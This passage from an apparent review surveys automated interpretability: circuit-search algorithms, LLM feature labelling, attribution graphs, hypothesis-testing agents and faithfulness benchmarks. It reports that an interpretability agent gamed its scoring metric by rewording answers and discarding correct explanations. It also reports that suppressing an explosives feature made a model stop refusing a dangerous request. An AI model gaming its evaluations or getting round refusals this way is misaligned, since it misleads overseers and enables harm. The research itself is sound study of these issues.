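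Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which words in a prompt matter. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' input vectors in several proportions and averages the gradients:

score = (e′ − e) × average gradient over m blends of the two prompts.

They used m = 5 steps. If the activation in the example moves in proportion to the blend, its five values are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true effect is −1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer to it. The blending also lets researchers use KL divergence as the metric. This doesn't work with plain EAP, because the divergence is at its minimum on the unaltered model, so every gradient is zero.

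On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was largest for tasks such as subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. This was partly because EAP's score for the edge from the input to the first MLP layer was too low. On the indirect-object task, with logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by real patching soon passed 80%. Hanna and colleagues also showed that a circuit can share most of its components with one found by hand and still be unfaithful, which weakens earlier results that relied on this overlap.

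Researchers are still fixing errors in the approximation behind attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that most circuit-discovery algorithms still do not guarantee that their circuits are faithful.

### A search procedure that carries over

ACDC and EAP-IG start from scratch for every new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a single program to prune circuits for many behaviours, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The program starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 Small that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it removes up to 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges out of one component, or stops. The reward is larger for smaller circuits, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

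Khadka trained MechRL on twelve behaviours, four variants each of the indirect-object, year and docstring tasks, and then applied it to seven new ones. For the six with published circuits, it recovered most or all of the components that earlier researchers had named. The table compares the methods on four behaviours by the size of the circuit each needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9. The EAP-IG results use logit difference as the metric. MechRL had some extra training on the last two behaviours.

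| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 edges, 11,918 runs | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges, 2,528 runs |
| Later year | 84 edges, 4,383 runs | 100 edges | 464 edges, 2,529 runs |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 edges, 4,155 runs | 100 edges | 390 edges, 2,422 runs |
| Simple syllogism | 108 edges, 7,682 runs | Not reached with 3,000 edges | 290 edges, 2,446 runs |

The run count for MechRL excludes about 600,000 runs for the original training and 40,000 for the extra training on each new behaviour. Khadka acknowledges that ACDC finds smaller circuits and that EAP-IG takes far less compute. MechRL's advantage is that what it learns on some behaviours helps with others. It also does more than copy EAP-IG's ranking, since 30% to 50% of the edges it kept would not have been included in a circuit of the same size chosen by that ranking. Deleting those edges made the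 circuit less faithful on nine of ten behaviours.

Like ACDC, MechRL automates only the search, and it still depends on the initial 3,000 edges. Khadka had to leave out induction, one of the best-known behaviours in the field, because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges.

### Labelling features by the million

Other researchers start with individual neurons or features and have a language model describe what each one responds to. In the OpenAI work mentioned above, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and asked it for a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity on each token from the explanation alone. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Most scored poorly, though just over 1,000 scored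 at least 0.8. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than human-written ones.

Neurons with several meanings are hard to label in a phrase, so later researchers applied the same idea to SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used this procedure:

1. Train an SAE on the model's activity.
2. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
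3. Show another language model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description.
4. Give the description to a scoring model, together with new passages, and ask which of them activate the feature.

One feature activated on phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and its label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

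In the last step, the scoring model uses the label to predict whether each passage activates the feature. Suppose it sees 100 passages that do and 100 that don't. If it correctly accepts 80 of the first group and correctly rejects 90 of the second, the label's accuracy is (80 + 90) / 200 = 85%. Paulo and colleagues call this detection. In a variant called fuzzing, some passages have the wrong tokens marked, and the scoring model must identify which markings are right. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for Bills and colleagues' method and 0.59 for detection.

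Low cost is a large part of the case for this approach. The research group EleutherAI, where Paulo worked, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Checking the labels can cost more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used this pipeline on 540 features for about $50, of which $45 was spent on scoring the labels.

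The quality of the labels depends on which passages the labelling model sees. Labels based only on the passages with the strongest activations were precise but failed on weaker ones, while labels based on the whole range were sometimes too vague to be useful. A researcher who also scored the labels only on the strongest passages would never notice that they failed on weaker ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues got misleading labels for BERT because they also read only the top examples.

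A label can also predict when a feature is active without revealing what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description. For such cases, they proposed a separate score that measures how much manipulating the feature makes its label easier to guess from the text the model writes. Features with poor fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test. For the older neuron labels, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates and little causal effect, even for the labels GPT-4 was most confident in.

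### Attribution graphs

Circuit searches don't label the parts they find, and the feature pipeline labels features but doesn't show how they connect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, combines the two approaches. Its five-step method produces attribution graphs, which show how features led to one output on one prompt. The paper lists "exploratory, hypothesis-free analysis" among the method's main benefits.

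1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This is a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the outputs of the MLP layers, and each of its features can contribute to several layers.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. In an 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.
3. For the prompt under study, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and fix the attention patterns at their original values, so that the output matches exactly.
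4. Compute the edges. The weight of an edge is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second, and the weights leading into a feature add up to its total input.
5. Prune the graph. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good example of the method's value. One path estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit, as expected from the graph. Other researchers had already found similar shortcuts in language models, but here nobody had to specify them before the search.

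People still do much of the work of reading a graph, which often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also grouped features by hand. For example, when the model completed an acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. No automatic grouping method they tried covered all the cases they needed. They then chose which part of the graph to present, leaving out features that were necessary but uninteresting, and tested their account by suppressing groups of features in the original model.

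These steps can produce errors even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature against every possible sum. The researchers had concluded from example texts alone that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. They expected such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as different kinds of refusal.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves some of the most interesting parts of the calculation out of the graph. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that mention, which is what earlier work on induction heads had explained.

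The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To find these, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They again had to choose contrasting prompts and guess that familiarity was the relevant difference. Anthropic later made the method available for models with public weights. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as a partial view of the steps a model takes.

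### What people decide before a search begins

A circuit search such as ACDC depends on six human choices: the task, the contrasting prompts, the metric, the type of ablation, the threshold and the unit of analysis. Conmy and colleagues' results on the docstring task show how much three of these choices can matter. The full model has 1,377 edges. A lower KL divergence means the circuit's output is closer to the full model's.

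| Metric | Value put in place of an ablated edge | Threshold | Edges kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | From a contrasting prompt | 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 |
| KL divergence | From a contrasting prompt | 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 |
| Logit difference | From a contrasting prompt | 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 |
| Logit difference | Zero | 0.067 | 177 | 3.35 |

No setting was best on every task. Zero ablation did badly here and on the indirect-object task, but it recovered the circuits perfectly in two tiny models built from known programs. Contrasting prompts worked poorly in those models. The choice of metric can also make the search miss a whole type of component. With logit difference, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold, because removing them improves the score.

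The contrasting prompts determine which information the search can detect. For the indirect-object task, Conmy and colleagues replaced all the names, while Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John", for instance to "Sally". A language model processes text from left to right, so with Hanna and colleagues' prompts, the activations before the changed word are identical in both runs and patching them has no effect. The previous-token heads act earlier, at "went", so a search with these prompts cannot detect their contribution.

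People also choose the task, and they usually prefer one with a clear right answer. Conmy and colleagues recommend a narrowly defined behaviour because a vague one would mix several circuits. A narrow definition makes the result easier to interpret, but it limits the search to behaviours that somebody has already noticed and can measure.

The choice of units limits how much detail an automatic search can find. One head in the docstring model does two different jobs at two positions in the text, but ACDC could not separate them because Conmy and colleagues had treated each head as a single unit across all positions to save time. Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to find out how GPT-2 Small completes "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" with "she". To their surprise, the search showed that much of the information about gender passes through an MLP layer at the word "is". It could show this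 only because they had decided beforehand to treat the important words as separate units.

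## The case for AI agents that make and test their own hypotheses

A search such as ACDC returns a list of parts, but someone still has to work out what they do. On the third view of automation, a language model can do this work. It proposes what a component or feature does, designs an experiment to test the proposal, and revises the proposal if the result contradicts it.

Having an agent make and test its own hypotheses is worthwhile only if its experiments can prove them wrong and the agent then changes or drops those that fail. Its final explanations must also be better than one-shot labels, which take far less compute to produce.

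The idea was first tried on image models. In 2024 Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues presented MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which generates and edits pictures to find out what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to photographs of dogs on grass. The agent can generate a picture of a dog on a beach, or edit the dog out of the original, and check which change makes the response disappear. A one-shot labeller has only photographs that someone has already collected, so if every dog in them is on grass, it can't determine whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass.

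Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied the approach to language models in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. In their system, InterpAgent, a supervising agent passes requests to two others. FeatureExplainer works out what a given feature responds to, and FeatureFinder looks for features worth explaining. They tested it mainly on SAE features from Gemma-2, a family of small open models from Google.

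### Competing explanations and contrasting prompts

FeatureExplainer starts from one or more guesses, which can come from the user, an existing label or the texts that most activate the feature.

1. For each hypothesis, write 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not.
2. Run the prompts through the model and record the feature's real activations.
3. Score the hypothesis on seven measures and rank it against its rivals on each.
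4. Average the ranks, find the measures on which the hypotheses did worst, and write new hypotheses to fix those weaknesses. A poor detection score, for example, suggests that a hypothesis is too broad.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or stop early if the same hypothesis stays on top and new control prompts reveal no more exceptions.
6. If hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, report them all and flag the feature as polysemantic.

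Only two of the seven measures directly compare how active the feature is on the two sets of prompts. One is a standard significance test, and the other is Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation on the first set − mean activation on the controls) / standard deviation within the sets.

For example, if the means were 6 and 2 and the standard deviation were 2, d would be 2, which is a very large difference. Four other measures depend on a language model's judgement, including versions of the detection and fuzzing tests that Paulo and colleagues used. The last measure compares the meaning of the hypothesis with the meaning of the prompts.

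The results for one Gemma-2 feature show what the loop can do and how noisy it is. The table gives shortened versions of the hypotheses, and a lower average rank is better.

| Hypothesis | Cohen's d | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2: informal French about technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Round 1: colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting | 2.24 | 2.28 |
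| Round 4: informal French about technology | 1.39 | 3.21 |
| Round 3: informal French about technology and troubleshooting | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| Existing one-shot label: knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology | 0.00 | 4.07 |

The one-shot label had missed that the texts were in French, and the mistake showed up as a d of zero when the label was tested. But the four refined hypotheses are almost identical, and the one tested in round 3 failed badly because the control prompts activated the feature more than the prompts meant to activate it. The result of a test therefore seems to depend a lot on which 24 prompts the agent writes.

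A failed prediction only lowers a hypothesis's rank on two of the seven measures, without eliminating it, and the round 3 version still finished above the one-shot label. Khan and colleagues' stricter rule requires their agent to state in advance which results would refute its hypothesis.

To compare refinement with one-shot labelling, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had the same model write a one-shot label and then up to four refined ones. They counted how often each kind ranked first.

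| Model writing the hypotheses | Features | One-shot label first | A refined label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that refinement consistently outperforms the one-shot baseline, but these numbers don't support that. Each feature had five candidate labels, four of them refined. If all five were equally good, a refined label would come first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini's result matches that rate, and Claude's is better than chance by only two features out of 60. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won almost twice as often as it would by chance, so the average refinement probably made the label worse. A fairer comparison would either let the one-shot method write five labels too and keep the best, or compare only the agent's final label with the one-shot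 label on new prompts.

The loop does give a researcher a record of the alternatives it tried, which a single label does not. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" had similar scores, and the agent reported that one label wasn't enough. With GPT-4o mini, the loop took 13 model calls and cost about $0.006 per feature, compared with $0.0002 for one call.

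### Finding features through a nearest-neighbour graph

FeatureExplainer has to be given a feature to explain. A researcher who wants to study how a model handles Spanish usually doesn't know which of its thousands of features to look at, so FeatureFinder searches for candidates.

1. Collect prompts in labelled groups, such as 500 prompts in each of 20 languages.
2. Record how active every feature is on every prompt, and rescale the values so that a few very large ones don't dominate.
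3. Compress each prompt's values into a short list of numbers and link the prompt to the 15 others with the most similar lists. The result is the nearest-neighbour graph.
4. Divide the graph into clusters of closely linked prompts.
5. Test each feature for higher activity in one group than in the rest, correcting for the large number of tests. Keep it only if the difference is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.
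6. Have a language model discard candidates that are not specific to the category.

The graph's clusters matched the 20 languages better than those from two standard methods. On a scale where 0 is a random grouping and 1 a perfect one, the graph scored 0.315 and the better alternative 0.130. In a smaller test with 200 prompts in each of 17 languages, the graph scored only 0.024 and split the prompts into 271 clusters. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to having less data.

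The search produced 8,353 candidates for five language families, and the screening model kept 69. These were more active on text from their own language family than on random text, but that result adds little because FeatureFinder had selected them for nearly the same property.

Steering is a better test because it can show whether a feature affects the output. When the researchers strengthened one "Spanish" feature, the model continued "Hello, my name is" with "Carlos" and the University of Costa Rica instead of "Michael" and the University of Iowa. They also asked the system for a feature related to explosives and weakened the one it found. The model then stopped refusing a dangerous request, but still refused an unrelated illicit one and answered harmless questions normally. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the labels predict the effects of steering.

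The comparison with human work used a weight-sparse transformer, a model whose training forces most of its weights to zero so that its circuits are easier to follow. Gao and colleagues had spent about a day working out by hand how such a model closes quotation marks in Python code, and had identified four important neurons in its first layer. FeatureFinder found two of them in under two minutes. It missed a third because the prompts were grouped by type of quotation mark, single or double, and that neuron responds to both alike. It missed the fourth because that neuron's role shows up in a different part of the calculation from the one FeatureFinder measured.

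The automatic search therefore still relied on someone's idea of which categories mattered. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that FeatureFinder needs labelled groups, and they leave finding features without them to future work. They ran FeatureExplainer on the top neurons for 14 kinds of Python syntax, and its hypotheses predicted activation with 75% accuracy on average. It did best on categories with an obvious marker, such as import statements.

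### A tool for each failure of one-shot labels

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne first looked for the mistakes that an agent would have to fix. They checked 50 labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's library for one-shot labelling, had produced for SAE features from Gemma-2-2B. By their criteria, 19 of the labels failed, and they gave their agent tools to address each type of failure.

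| Failure | Labels | Example | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A feature for recorded evidence looks like one for "video" | Sample weaker activations and write prompts that should not activate the feature |
| Describes the input when the feature predicts the output | 7 | A feature anticipates a next word related to applications | See which next tokens the feature promotes, and steer the model |
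| Wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", when the pattern is tokens ending in "u" | Score the label and revise it |
| Hard to read | 3 | 89 words for a pattern that takes 14 to describe | Save observations and combine them at the end |

The agent's most useful tool was the one for testing hypotheses. For example, the agent tested whether the word "video" was enough to activate the first feature in the table by writing sentences about music videos. They did not activate the feature, which ruled out that explanation. In another case, Delphi had attributed a feature's activity to the word "on", but the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns related to television. An agent can therefore refute a plausible guess and find a better one, at least for features chosen because the one-shot label had failed.

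On average, the agent's explanations were no better than Delphi's, scoring 81.6% to Delphi's 83.8% across 27 features. Each method scored higher on 13 features. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote and scored the explanations, so a stronger agent might do better.

There are also good reasons to doubt the scores. Human experts who could test prompts and steer the model averaged only 67.6%. They described one feature as responding to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The longer explanation covers more of the feature's weaker activations, but was harder for the scoring model to apply. The test also penalised explanations of a feature's effect on the output, which the agent's steering tool was meant to produce. For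 the feature that predicts words about applications, a human explanation of this kind scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input.

The agent adapted by rarely using the steering tool, which did nothing for its score. On one feature it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its answer in 45 attempts for a gain of 2%. In several runs it reached a correct explanation and replaced it with a worse one. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that all three methods may be close to a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean one-sentence explanation. But a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi, so the agent hadn't reached the ceiling. The study shows most clearly that an agent can run good experiments and then ignore the results if its instructions reward something else.

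### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

If SAE features are part of the problem, agents could study the model's own neurons instead. Cammarata argues for this in the essay introduced earlier, published on 15 October 2026. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons looked too tangled to understand. If most neurons are legible, researchers can skip SAEs, study neurons and circuits directly, and "run experiments at agentic scale" to test their explanations.

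Much of the essay is about old evidence from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. The model's most famous tangled neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. In another well-known case, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example.

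Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes tested superposition more directly, since it predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated concepts. According to Cammarata, the smaller networks instead used broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This is good evidence against the superposition account of InceptionV1, although "easy to interpret" is a risky standard, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in most of the random directions they examined.

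For language models, the main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, the OpenAI labelling project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools explain some of the difference. For example, one neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. But the two studies also used different models and measures, and Cammarata says the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

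The companion study by Tigges and colleagues tested agents' descriptions of neurons in two ways. A model used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' activity token by token. In the range where the neurons were most active, the simulated values repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neurons. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. A wrong description would be unlikely to pass either test, so the results support the claim that agents can explain neurons. But the tests didn't compare the agents with one-shot labelling of the same neurons. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

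### Replies from sceptics

The essay received a lot of attention, and MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata about it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the magazine's report, includes several critical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the essay uses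 the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

That question may matter more than whether individual neurons are legible. Tigges and colleagues had found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B increased loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each model still needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons.

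The price of labelling every neuron is no longer the main obstacle. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and describing them all would cost between $8,000 and $2.3 million at the per-feature costs in the two agent studies above. A researcher would then have 286,000 descriptions that might bear on a single token, and would still need to know how those neurons work together.

Legible neurons would also leave other parts of the model unexplained. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that MLP neurons probably don't use superposition, partly because it would cause too much interference between concepts, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. If so, an agent that explained every neuron correctly would still have to untangle the signals passing between them. The 90%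 figure also needs an independent check, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

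## Whether automatically found circuits and features hold up

Search algorithms and AI agents can produce explanations with little effort, but an explanation is only useful if it is true of the model. For circuits, tests so far don't clearly favour either people or algorithms. The better search methods do well in small models whose circuits are known in advance, while the most famous circuits found by hand fail strict statistical tests. The problem with features is more basic, because the usual scores can be almost as high for a network that has learned nothing as for a trained one.

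### Models built around a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so researchers often compare the circuit a search finds with one found by hand, which may itself be wrong. They can avoid this problem by building a model whose circuit they know. Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues, converts a short human-written program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network used for language models. One such program outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

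Conmy and colleagues had tried their search algorithm ACDC on two Tracr models, and it did poorly when it took its replacement values from contrasting prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced this to the list of correct edges used to score it. The list contained the edges that matter under zero ablation, but the searches patched in values from other prompts. For example, one edge in the x-counting model matters only because it carries the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. Patching leaves the information intact, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge counts as unnecessary. Once Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the list and the searches, ACDC and two other search methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

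This is weak evidence about real models, since most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero and it has no superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic models around known circuits. Their collection has 86 small models. Of these, 85 carry out Tracr programs, and one carries out a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. For each model, they assigned the steps of the program to particular components and trained the model to meet three requirements:

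1. The model gives the right output.
2. Swapping in an assigned component's activation from another input changes the output exactly as the same swap would in the original program.
3. Swapping in any other component's activation changes nothing.

Earlier training methods lacked the third requirement. Without it, a model that computes 3x + 2 could do part of the calculation in the assigned component and the rest elsewhere, and the supposedly known circuit would be wrong. Gupta and colleagues trained the models until they met the second and third requirements on every validation example. They then tested the models with two kinds of ablation not used in training. Under mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output, but under zero ablation, components outside it did too. This may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, although many researchers consider zero ablation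 unreliable.

Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork-probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two methods. The scores for EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps, were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's. Plain EAP did badly, possibly because the training had left these models with very small gradients.

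Each of these models performs one simple algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the collection as a minimum standard. A method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a large model, but passing does not guarantee that it will.

### Search methods on ordinary language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared search methods on one model with a known indirect-object circuit and on four ordinary models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, school science questions and simple multiple-choice questions about colours.

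For the known circuit, they measured how well each method ranked the edges. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. For the ordinary models they had no right answer, so they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and calculated

circuit–model distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, from k = 0 to k = 1,

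where *k* is the proportion of edges kept and *f(k)* is the faithfulness of that circuit. A distance of 0 means that the circuit matches the model at every size. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small: distance (lower is better) | Colour questions, Llama 3.1 8B: distance | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B: distance |
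|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

EAP and both versions of EAP-IG are clearly better than chance in every column. Attribution patching of whole components did much worse, probably because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges, so these circuits can't be as small. Even the better methods found less faithful circuits on the science questions, which are closer to what people use language models for. The method that blends inputs reproduced the models' behaviour best on average, but plain EAP ranked the true edges slightly better. The edge ranking was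 tested on only one small model, and random scores got 0.44 there, which suggests that luck can shift the results by several points.

Patching edges one at a time measures the effects that the gradient methods only estimate, yet it ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than guessing. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it, since it is slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge can poorly predict the effect of removing many together, as with backup heads.

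The distances look better than they should because large circuits dominate the average. Half of the range of *k* covers circuits with more than half of the model's edges, and few people would call such a circuit an explanation. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with fewer than 3% of the edges (almost 1,000 in GPT-2 Small) and everything with more would have a distance of 0.03.

Three other teams have since submitted eight new circuit methods to the benchmark, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, which reduced the distance on colour questions in the small model Qwen-2.5 from 0.05 to 0.04. Another team removed edges whose scores were positive on some samples and negative on others. This cut the distance on the easier science questions in Gemma-2 2B from 0.04 to 0.03,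 but on colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B its method scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. A third method scored 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues say that all the submissions match or beat the strongest earlier methods, which is too generous given these failures. None of the new methods has a score on the known circuit, so the gains may not mean that they find the right edges more often.

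### Strict tests of circuits found by hand

Comparisons like these would favour people if manual circuits were reliable. Shi and colleagues tested four of them, along with two Tracr circuits, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They used three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
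- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. To find out what an unnecessary edge looks like, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing edges from those.

| Circuit | Source | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
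|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | Built in | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small model | By hand | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small model | By hand | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | By hand | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 Small | By hand | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from a real language model failed every test, though both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The equivalence test is also very demanding, since a circuit that did slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail it. The passes need some caution too, because a circuit passes the first two tests if the researchers find no significant problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often those tests would miss a real problem.

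The minimality failures matter most for automation. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the later-year circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Conmy and colleagues had treated these circuits as the correct answers when evaluating ACDC, so a search scored lower if it correctly left out an unnecessary edge.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

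Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Miller and colleagues measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got values above 100% and below 0%. A value above 100% means the circuit scores the right name further above the wrong one than the full model does, and a negative value means it scores the wrong name higher.

Wang and colleagues had ablated whole attention heads, although their account of the circuit also specifies which heads pass information to which. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the individual connections outside the circuit, the score rose. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated connections only at the token positions that the circuit specifies. This worried them because that version of the test best matches the original hypothesis. Ablating at every token position lowered the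 score, as did replacing averages with values from single prompts. The number of sentences used to calculate the averages also affected the score.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score too. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

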